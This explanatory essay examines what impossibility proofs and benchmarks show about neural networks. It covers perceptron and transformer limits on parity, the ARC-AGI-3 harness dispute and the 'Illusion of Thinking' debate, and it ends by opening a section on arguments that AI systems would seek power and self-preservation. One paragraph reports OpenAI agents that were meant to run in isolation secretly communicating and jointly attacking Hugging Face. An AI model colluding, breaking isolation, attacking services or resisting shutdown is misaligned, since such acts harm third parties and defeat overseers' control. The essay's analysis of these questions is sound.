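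In the simplest case each test reads a single point, which makes the perceptron a single threshold unit. With two inputs *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> and threshold *θ*, it outputs 1 when *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> > *θ*. Exclusive-or is the function that equals 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. To compute it, the unit would have to satisfy four inequalities:

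- inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ *θ*;
- inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so *w*<sub>1</sub> > *θ*;
- inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so *w*<sub>2</sub> > *θ*;
- inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> ≤ *θ*.

Adding the second and third gives *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> > 2*θ*. Since *θ* is not negative, 2*θ* is at least *θ*, so *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> > *θ*, which contradicts the fourth. No weights work, so no training method can find any.

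A second layer solves the problem. One hidden unit outputs 1 when *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> > 0.5, and another does so when *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> > 1.5. The output unit subtracts the second from the first and outputs 1 if the result exceeds 0.5.

| *x*<sub>1</sub> | *x*<sub>2</sub> | At least one input on | Both inputs on | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
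| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Perceptrons as Minsky and Papert's book defines them can compute exclusive-or, although people often say the book proved they can't. The definition allows a test to read more than one point. A perceptron with a threshold of 0.5 computes exclusive-or if it has two single-point tests, each with weight 1, and a third test, "are both points on?", with weight −2. It doesn't need a hidden layer of trained units.

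Minsky and Papert studied how many points a single test must be able to read for a given task, and they called the smallest sufficient number the task's order. Exclusive-or, which has order 2, is the two-point case of parity, the question of whether the number of points that are on is odd or even. They proved that parity on *n* points has order *n*, so at least one test must read the whole grid.

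The proof uses the fact that shuffling the points doesn't change their parity. If a perceptron computes parity with tests that each read at most *d* points, then its weighted sum, averaged over every possible shuffle, still falls on the correct side of the threshold. This average depends only on *k*, the number of points that are on, and it is a polynomial in *k* of degree at most *d*. As *k* goes from 0 to *n*, the total number of points, the average has to switch sides *n* times. A polynomial of degree *d* can switch sides at most *d* times, so *d* must be at least *n*. On a 20 by 20 grid, a perceptron would need a test that reads all 400 points, and such a test could compute parity by itself.

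The theorem covers only perceptrons that have one layer of adjustable weights and whose tests each read a limited part of the input, but many people took it to cover neural networks in general.

Minsky and Papert offered only a conjecture about networks with more layers. They wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this judgment the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. One reason for their doubts was that nobody had a learning theorem for many layers like the one for perceptrons, which guarantees that if suitable weights exist, a simple rule for correcting errors will find them. In 1986 David Rumelhart and colleagues showed that a network with a hidden layer, starting from random weights, could learn parity for inputs of a fixed length.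 This was evidence against the conjecture, but it did not contradict Minsky and Papert's theorems.

The usual story, repeated in the university course notes *Chapter 9*, is that the theorems were correct but the AI community's interpretation of them led it to nearly abandon neural networks for over a decade. In *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (1993), the sociologist Mikel Olazaran tries to explain how the dispute ended, following it separately for Rosenblatt, Bernard Widrow's group and the group at the research institute SRI. He has argued that researchers in the area could and did read the proofs differently. On his account, the view that neural networks were finished became the official reading because symbolic AI, the rival approach based on explicit rules and symbols, was gaining funding and authority at the time. If he is right, the effect of the book that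 published the proofs is poor evidence of what its readers thought the mathematics had shown.

Minsky and Papert also felt misread, in their case because they thought people had failed to learn their book's intended lesson. The online commentary *reading perceptron book* recounts that they reissued the book in 1988, when neural networks were popular again, with a new prologue and epilogue that explained the lesson at length.

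### Parity in transformers

Parity later became a standard test problem for transformers too. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in its input, and each layer updates these lists with information from other positions. Attention heads move this information by scoring the positions and taking a weighted average of their contents. Practical models use soft attention, which gives some weight to every position available to the head. The early proofs instead used hard attention, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring position.

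Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that no hard-attention transformer can compute parity for inputs of every length. Hahn sets a few input bits to values that attract the heads' attention, so that the heads ignore nearly everything else, and repeats this for each layer in turn. For any share of the bits above zero, say 10%, there is a way to set that share of any sufficiently long input so that the output depends on at most *c* bits, where *c* doesn't grow with the length of the input. With a long enough input, most of the remaining bits don't affect the output, so flipping one of them changes the parity but not the transformer's answer.

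The argument works because flipping any bit of a string changes its parity. It doesn't apply to checking whether a string is all 1s, because a single 0 makes the answer no, and a hard-attention head can attend directly to a 0 if there is one.

For soft attention, Hahn proved something weaker. If the network's functions are smooth enough, changing one bit of an *n*-bit input changes the output by at most a constant divided by *n*. The outputs for odd and even strings therefore move closer together as strings get longer. In the abstract, Hahn combines the two results and concludes that self-attention, whether soft or hard, cannot model languages like parity unless the number of layers or heads grows with input length. But the soft-attention result limits how confident the network can be. A network that gives "odd" a probability of 50.01% for every odd string and 49.99% for every even one is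 always right if the more probable answer is taken as its answer.

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built such a network with two layers:

1. A head in the first layer averages over all positions, which gives *k*/*n*, where *k* is the number of 1s. (Here *n* counts a special start token as well as the bits.)
2. The rest of the first layer uses this number to mark position *k*.
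3. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another to even positions. The difference between their results shows whether the mark is on an odd or an even position.

Hahn's kind of hard attention can't do the first step, because a head that copies a single position can't count. Chiang and Cholak ran their network on strings of up to 1,000 bits, and it made no errors. Its confidence was tiny, as Hahn's result predicts. When *n* is 1,000, their formula gives the correct answer a probability of at most about 50.00005%. They could raise the confidence as high as they liked with layer normalization, a standard step that rescales the numbers in a layer, but only by leaving out a small constant that practical implementations add for stability.

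The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports that self-attention models cannot compute parity for inputs of arbitrary length, under Hahn's smoothness assumptions. This is true if a network must stay confident on long inputs, but not if it only has to favour the right answer.

In Chiang and Cholak's design, the number that marks each position in the string depends on the string's total length, which isn't available at most positions in an ordinary language model. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) gives a three-layer design without that dependence, but every position must still attend to every other, including later ones. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) gives a four-layer design that uses soft attention, needs no layer normalization and also works when each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones.

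A transformer with one layer cannot compute parity on long enough inputs, however precise its arithmetic, but two layers are enough. The proof for one layer uses average sensitivity, which is the number of bits whose flipping would change a function's answer, averaged over all inputs of length *n*. Parity's average sensitivity is *n*, because flipping any bit changes the answer. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that the average sensitivity of any function a one-layer transformer can compute grows no faster than √*n*, up to logarithmic factors. For 10,000 bits, √*n* is 100.

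None of these designs came out of training. Chiang and Cholak found, as others had before them, that transformers do not learn parity in practice. They also tried a much easier task, reporting whether the first bit of a string is a 1. Transformers can express this too, but ones trained on short strings could fail on longer ones, because attention to the first position weakens as more positions compete with it. Multiplying the attention scores by log *n* fixed the problem. A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training will find them.

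### Composing rearrangements of five objects

Hahn's limit for hard attention doesn't apply to the networks people use. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, found a limit for transformers more like those networks. They mainly assume that, for an input of *n* tokens, each number in the network has at most a fixed multiple of log *n* bits, which is enough to record a position in the input but not to pack the whole input into one number. The number of layers is the same for all inputs. They proved that such a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC<sup>0</sup>.

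TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that can be solved by circuits built from threshold gates, each of which tests whether at least *k* (or at most *k*) of its input bits are 1. The circuits have a fixed number of layers, and the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal also require that a program with very little memory can generate the circuit for each input length, since otherwise the class would include problems that no algorithm can solve.

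Parity and multiplication of whole numbers are both in TC<sup>0</sup>, so this theorem doesn't rule out computing either. It therefore doesn't explain why GPT-5 multiplied so badly with minimal reasoning in the tests by Kreitner and colleagues.

Tracking a series of rearrangements probably does lie outside the class. Five cups labelled A to E stand in a row, and each of *n* instructions rearranges them. The task is to give the final order. "Swap the first two" followed by "move the last to the front" turns ABCDE into EBACD, while the same instructions in reverse order produce AEBCD. So counting how often each instruction occurs isn't enough.

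With two cups, each instruction either swaps them or leaves them alone, so the task is parity. With three or four cups the order of instructions matters, but the rearrangements still break down into stages that reduce to counting, which is no longer true with five. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that composing rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC<sup>1</sup>, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve when the number of layers grows like log *n*. If a TC<sup>0</sup> circuit could track five cups, TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

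Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem therefore implies, if TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> differ, that no transformer of the kind they describe can read instructions for five cups and immediately give the correct order for lists of every length. It implies little about short lists. A network could combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, taking 10 rounds for a thousand instructions and 20 for a million. If each round takes a few layers, a network with a hundred layers might in principle handle any list it is likely to receive. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that transformers can solve this sort of problem at all lengths if their depth grows in proportion to log *n*.

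A person would do the task differently, by writing down the order of the cups after each instruction. Language models can do the same with a chain of thought, which is text that a model produces before its answer and can read back as it continues. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds:

| Intermediate steps for an input of length *n* | What these transformers can solve |
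|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About log *n* | Only problems solvable with about log *n* bits of memory (the class L) |
| About *n* | Any task for a machine with a fixed number of states, including the five cups |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The five cups need only 120 states, one for each possible order. The proof for P shows that *t* written steps are enough to imitate *t* steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each new token records what the machine has just done, and attention retrieves what the machine wrote earlier. The construction assumes an idealized form of attention and small changes to the usual masking and normalization. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes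 a finding by Li and colleagues that a chain of thought also lets transformers with finite precision and a constant number of layers solve inherently serial problems.

The extra power comes from feeding the transformer's output back in as input. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2025 that a transformer given extra blank tokens, even a great many of them, still can't solve problems outside TC<sup>0</sup>, because it can process them all at once.

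"Exactly P" is also easy to overread. It means that every problem in P can be solved by some transformer, perhaps a different one for each problem. If a problem needs *n*<sup>3</sup> steps, an input of 1,000 tokens requires a billion tokens of working. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves think that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. The result also doesn't show that training will find the right weights. Work on that question has begun, for example in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025).

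The 2022 theorem covers transformers that answer in one pass. Anyone who reads it as a limit on language models that write out their working applies it too broadly and ignores the paper's caveats. Merrill and Sabharwal warned that a model which conditions on its earlier output violates their formal setup, and that their negative results concern exact solutions on sufficiently long inputs. The same trained network can be inside or outside the theorem's scope, depending on whether its harness lets it write before it answers, so "transformers" is too broad a class for a claim about what the theorem rules out.

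Merrill and Sabharwal also suggested, in a proposal they labelled speculative, that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. Transformers are quick to train because they process all positions in parallel, and TC<sup>0</sup> circuits are a mathematical model of extreme parallelism. Generalizing from transformers to equally parallel architectures is better than generalizing to all AI, because the proof relies on parallelism. In 2024, Merrill, Sabharwal and Jackson Petty supported the suggestion by proving the same TC<sup>0</sup> limit for common kinds of state-space models, a rival architecture that was supposed to be better at keeping track of a changing state.

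### Human-like AI by machine learning

The third result assumes nothing about transformers or any other particular network. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable if every method of solving it takes impractically long for large inputs.

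They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave. She can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution 𝒟, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. She may use any learning method, present or future. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program no longer than a given limit that produces human-like behaviour. The method only has to succeed with non-negligible probability, and the program only has to choose suitable behaviours more often than chance would by at least 1/*n*<sup>*d*</sup> for some fixed *d*, where *n* is the length of the description of a situation.

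The proof uses a problem that Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable in 2022. Somebody supplies samples of inputs, each with a yes-or-no label, and promises that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The problem is to say which. Van Rooij and colleagues argue as follows:

1. Suppose a fast learning method solves AI-by-Learning.
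2. Give it the samples from Hirahara's problem in place of human behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh samples, repeat this many times, and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

This would solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which is impossible if the standard assumptions of complexity theory are right. They therefore conclude that the fast learning method can't exist.

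Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to step 2. The main text of the paper containing the proof introduces 𝒟 as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof needs a method that works for *any* distribution from which a computer can sample efficiently. A method might learn well from human behaviour but fail on Hirahara's samples, and then step 2 yields nothing and there is no contradiction. If the method has to work on every such distribution, the proof can go through, but the problem becomes learning arbitrary functions from examples, and researchers have known since the 1980s that this can't be done efficiently.

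To show that the argument has gone wrong, Guerzhoy replaces "human-like AI" in it with the classification of pictures in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, because the proof uses no fact about human behaviour. The proof would then show that learning to classify those pictures is intractable, though neural networks have done it successfully since 2012. It would also show that learning to tell dark images from bright ones is intractable.

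The theorem shows that every efficient learning method fails on some distribution, but van Rooij and colleagues need every efficient method to fail on the distribution of human behaviour. This mistake resembles the one Turing found in the mathematical objection to thinking machines.

They could reply that human behaviour comes close to being arbitrary. They stress that people can take up arbitrary beliefs, solve arbitrary new problems and, with pen and paper, in principle carry out any computation. Guerzhoy finds this defence unproven. People's chess moves, for instance, have to follow the rules of chess, and a distribution constrained by such rules is far from arbitrary. It is also not obvious that people can execute any algorithm in their heads. If they use paper and the data include what they write, learning may become much easier. Hiding information, such as the secret key someone uses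 to encrypt messages, can make the data unlearnable, but anyone who relies on this has to explain why failing to learn such data matters for human-like AI.

Because Dr. Ingenia has better data and an easier target than any real engineer, Van Rooij and colleagues also present their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of building human-like AI. But her method must work on every distribution, which makes her task harder than the real one, so the result does not establish that bound.

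Their claim that existing AI systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard is harder still to accept. Suppose a behaviour is a typed reply of a hundred characters. Nearly all strings of that length are gibberish, so the chance of picking a suitable one at random is practically zero. If only one in a hundred of a chatbot's replies were something a person might say, it would still beat chance by a wide margin, and current chatbots do far better than that. This suggests that human behaviour isn't among the distributions that defeat learning methods, though it doesn't refute a theorem about what happens as *n* grows.

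The class was therefore too wide in two places. The proof covers methods that must learn from any efficiently sampled data, and the conclusion covers every AI system that anyone might make in the near future by learning from human data. Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, gives a more careful version, in which learning a model of human cognition is intractable "without additional assumptions on the class of models". But this still qualifies the class of models, while Guerzhoy's main complaint is about the class of data. The broad version remains in use. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest warn psychologists against combining weak theory with AI hype, arguing in part that AI systems cannot realistically have people's domain-general capacities.

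Guerzhoy thinks a valid proof that machine learning can't produce human-like AI would need to define "human-like" precisely and deal with inductive bias, the built-in tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, for example, learn well from photographs because their structure suits natural images. He doesn't claim that human-like AI is possible through machine learning, let alone inevitable. Perhaps nobody will ever find a bias that suits human behaviour in general, but no theorem rules it out.

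### What the proofs establish

Experiments could never have shown that a single threshold unit cannot compute exclusive-or, because there are infinitely many settings of its weights to try. Four inequalities are enough to prove it, so an engineer knows not to spend money on more data or longer training. The limits on one-layer transformers and hard attention are just as final. The five-cup limit is a little less certain because it depends on a conjecture about TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup>.

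An engineer can also use an impossibility proof to see what to change, because a system can do what the proof rules out only by violating one of its premises. Adding a hidden layer does this for exclusive-or, and writing out intermediate steps does it for the five cups. The proof applies to a particular product only if the product still meets the premises. A language model that uses a short program to track the cups doesn't meet them, since the program can keep track of their order outside the network.

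Van Rooij and colleagues prove less about human-like AI than they claim, but they do show that no efficient method can learn from every source of data, even when a short and perfect program for the task exists. If machine learning does produce human-like AI, it will be because human behaviour has some structure that the method can exploit. Anyone who expects this to happen has to explain what that structure is. Proving that it can't happen would require showing that the structure is missing or that the method can't exploit it.

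## Why one model got two scores on the same test

A harness that lets a transformer write out its working can take it outside the scope of a theorem, and a harness can also greatly change a test score. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests of AI, ran OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The foundation's report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives a best score of 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

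### The games and the scoring

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player sees the grid, makes one move and sees what changes. A game may allow up to five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the foundation's designers left out words, numbers and cultural conventions such as green meaning "go". Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

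The score measures efficiency as well as success. If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and an AI system takes *a* moves, the system gets (*h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup> for that level, with *h*/*a* capped at 1.15. A system that takes twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25%, one that takes ten times as many scores 1%, and one that doesn't finish the level scores zero. Later levels count more than early ones.

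Astra's score of 62.7% depends on which levels it finished and how many moves it took, so it isn't the percentage of games Astra solved. A system that finished every level with about 26% more moves than the baseline would score 63%. In games with five levels, a system could also score 63% by playing about as well as the baseline but never finishing the last level, which is worth a third of the total. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 public games.

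### What the harnesses let Astra remember

The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its replies. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets long, the adapter uses compaction, which condenses the older material so the model can keep using it. Neither harness contains any information about the games.

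ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it replies. These are four of them:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning effort. Without reasoning effort, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gap probably comes from better handling of long histories. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at $18,817 against $26,098. ARC Prize uses single runs, so differences of a point or two among the adapter scores may be chance.

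### The argument over the official harness

At the benchmark's launch in March 2026, ARC Prize ruled out special harnesses for official scores because it didn't want to measure the ingenuity of the people who wrote them. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on games the researchers hadn't seen. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, scored 0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. Because the Duke harness helped with some games but not others, the 97.1% was poor evidence of how the model would handle a new game.

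OpenAI objected to the official set-up in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

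This was a fair before-and-after comparison, but other comparisons with the 38.3% were not. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared it with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on a different set of 55 games, which ARC Prize keeps semi-private. It isn't clear which set is harder, because the *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as easier, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder. Sol, at least, did better on the public games, since it scored only 7.8% on the semi-private ones with the official harness.

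François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, replied to OpenAI that he still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that models tested with different settings might not be on equal terms. ARC Prize now publishes separately labeled scores for both of its harnesses.

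### Which claims the two scores support

ARC Prize calls the Standard harness "apples-to-apples" because all providers' models go through the same interface. Astra's 62.7% is therefore comparable to Sol's 7.8%. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which mixed the effect of a new model with that of a new harness. TNW made this comparison in its launch coverage and later corrected it.

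The 99.9% score supports the claim that a system made up of Astra and OpenAI's context management can play these games almost perfectly. We can also learn a good deal about the model from this score, because the adapter supplied no rules or strategies, so Astra must have worked them out. The 62.7% score supports a claim about what the model can do with only its own notes to rely on. It isn't a score for the network alone, since a program must always show the network the grid and carry out its moves.

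The same interface may also suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning throughout a conversation, so a harness that discards it puts them in unfamiliar conditions. Human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize holds that a future artificial general intelligence should manage anyway. That is a reasonable requirement in a test for general intelligence, but a model's performance in the software they will use matters more to someone choosing a model for work.

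A high score proves that a model can do the task with the harness used, but a model that scores low may still succeed with a different harness. With OpenAI's settings, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Strands Agents reports that its harness raised Opus 5's score from the official 30.16% to 99.95%, though this is a vendor's claim about its own product.

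Other models have since caught up with Astra's higher score. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% in November. It also lists Meta's Muse Spark Open at 0.42% and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 2.55%, both tested that autumn. "AI can play these games" is therefore true only if it means that some AI systems can, not all, even among language models released within a few weeks of each other.

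### "The Illusion of Thinking"

A similar dispute began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles that they could make steadily larger:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
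- In Checker Jumping, the player swaps two groups of checkers along a line.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models had no tools and had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better, and on large ones, the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. Some commentators took these results as proof that language models can't reason.

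Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), listing Claude Opus as a co-author. He later explained that he had meant it as a joke and that it contained mistakes. The paper's main objection was that the longest solutions didn't fit within the models' output limits.

The arithmetic shows where this is right. To move *n* disks, the player has to move the top *n* − 1 out of the way, move the largest disk, and then move the *n* − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives a minimum of 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves. If a model needs about ten tokens to write down a move, the lists have these lengths:

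| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 10,485,750 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a limit of 64,000 tokens, enough to list every move for twelve disks but not for thirteen. Beyond twelve, failing to list every move is not evidence about its reasoning, because the full list doesn't fit. But Claude was already failing at ten disks, where the list takes up less than a sixth of the limit. Lawsen's first version put the limit at seven or eight disks only because its formula wrongly had the token count growing with the square of the number of moves.

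Small slips, like those in long multiplication, explain the failures at ten disks better. Claude's first mistake often came at around move 100. If it got one move in a hundred wrong at random, its chance of completing all 1,023 would be about one in 30,000. A score that counts only perfect solutions can therefore fall to zero without any sudden loss of ability. But such slips can't explain every failure, because Claude solved five disks, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, yet failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. The Apple researchers suggested that it had probably seen few examples of that puzzle in training.

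Lawsen's second objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't cross under the rules in a boat that holds three people, so a model that correctly said so would have scored zero. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated the tests with solvable versions, and reasoning models then solved puzzles with more than a hundred pairs. But the models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when the researchers let them work in stages. The replies therefore refuted much of the River Crossing result, but not the failures on medium-sized towers.

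Lawsen also changed the form of the answer by asking several models for a program that would print the solution for fifteen disks. They wrote correct programs in under 5,000 tokens. This is a fair test of whether a model knows and can express a general method, which is in many programming textbooks, but not of whether it can carry out 32,767 moves without a mistake. "Can solve the Tower of Hanoi" can refer to either ability, so the Apple team and Lawsen could each be right about a different one.

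The Apple experiments covered a few models from early 2025, without tools and with a fixed allowance of tokens. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, by Meyerson and colleagues, describes a system that by November 2025 had completed all 1,048,575 moves for twenty disks without an error. The system asked a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for one move at a time, giving it the current position and a rule for choosing the next move. It repeated each request until one answer was far enough ahead of the others. Because the researchers supplied the strategy, the result shows reliable execution and not planning.

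The Tower of Hanoi is trivial for a current system that can run code. ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of today's models because they have to discover the rules for themselves. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. For one game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a maze solver, added rules for combat, and compared its predictions with what happened on the screen.

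Success at one family of puzzles doesn't guarantee success at another. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor far less on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older model.

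### Lin's four distinctions

People who argue about language models often move between the trained network and the product without noticing. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, tries to prevent this with four distinctions:

- the pretrained model and the deployed system built around it;
- the whole distribution of outputs that a model has learned and the particular outputs someone happens to see;
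- the information stored in a model's parameters, the information in its current input, and the information that a product keeps elsewhere, such as logs and user profiles;
- competence at a task and agency, which would involve beliefs, desires and intentions.

The slogan "just autocomplete" accurately describes pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token. Developers then train the network further on instructions and human preferences, which changes the parameters that pretraining set. They also put it in a harness, which is software that lets it search, run tools and carry out a sequence of actions. Knowing how developers pretrained a model therefore isn't enough to establish what a product built on it can do.

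Lin supports this with GeneGPT, a system that connects the language model Codex to genetics databases. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a test of questions about genes, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. Those were different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. Two medical trials are more informative because, Lin reports, only the workflow changed between them. In the first, from 2024, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only two percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. In the follow-up, the doctor and the AI system assessed the case separately, and the system then combined their assessments. Doctors using this workflow scored 82–85%, compared with 75% for doctors with conventional resources.

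Lin's distinction between kinds of memory also explains much of the argument about ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's two settings changed what was in Sol's input at each move, but not its parameters. The harness had been removing the record of what Sol had worked out, so Sol's low official score doesn't show that it can't learn from experience.

Another mistake is to treat competence as evidence of agency. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper counts goal-setting among the abilities it tests and refers to an agent's "own intrinsic drive". However, the prompt it gives for official runs includes the goal, which is to win. A high score shows that a system is competent at working out what winning consists of, but it is not evidence that the system wanted anything before it received the prompt.

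Lin is more confident about agency and experience than his evidence justifies. He says language models have no unified beliefs or intentions and no conscious experience, partly because they lack bodies and don't keep learning while in use. These are claims about a whole class of models, and each needs its own argument. His practical advice doesn't depend on these claims. He recommends testing "the deployed configuration" and reporting the prompts, tools, memory and workflow with the result.

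### One instance or many

A deployed configuration may run many instances of a model at once, where an instance is one running copy with its own inputs and history. ARC-AGI-3 tests one instance per game. Meyerson and colleagues needed many separate calls to the same small model to solve their Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and a single call would have been a poor guide to what the whole system could do.

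Running many instances can make a large difference by itself. If one instance has a 1% chance of solving a problem, and 500 instances try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 99%. Real copies share blind spots and so aren't fully independent, which means the true figure could be much lower. The group also needs some way to recognize the right answer among 500 attempts.

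When instances communicate, what one discovers can help all the others. Agno, which makes software for AI agents, ran its own trial with ARC-AGI-3 games and reports that a small Gemini model scored 37.33 by itself and 96.42 after receiving notes from other models' play. This is another vendor's unverified result, and passing on notes about the same games is very different from solving new ones. Still, it illustrates how an instance that fails alone may succeed in a group. Errors can spread the same way, so a group may also do worse than separate instances whose mistakes would have cancelled out.

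Behaviour can differ as much as ability. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be working in isolation, had communicated and jointly taken part in the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To predict how such a group will behave, testers have to run it as a group and report how many instances it contained, what they could share, and who or what combined their work.

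## Whether "most" AI systems would seek power

Testers can run existing agents but not future ones, so claims about what future systems will want rest largely on argument. One of the most influential arguments, about power, holds that AI systems with almost any goal would try to stay switched on, gather resources and gain influence, because doing so would help them achieve that goal. Since 2008, supporters and critics have restated the claim with more exact classes and quantifiers, and some versions have much better support than others.

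### Drives and convergent goals

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, unless their builders counteracted them. These included drives to survive, acquire resources, improve themselves and keep their goals unchanged. His claim was about nearly all systems in a very wide class.

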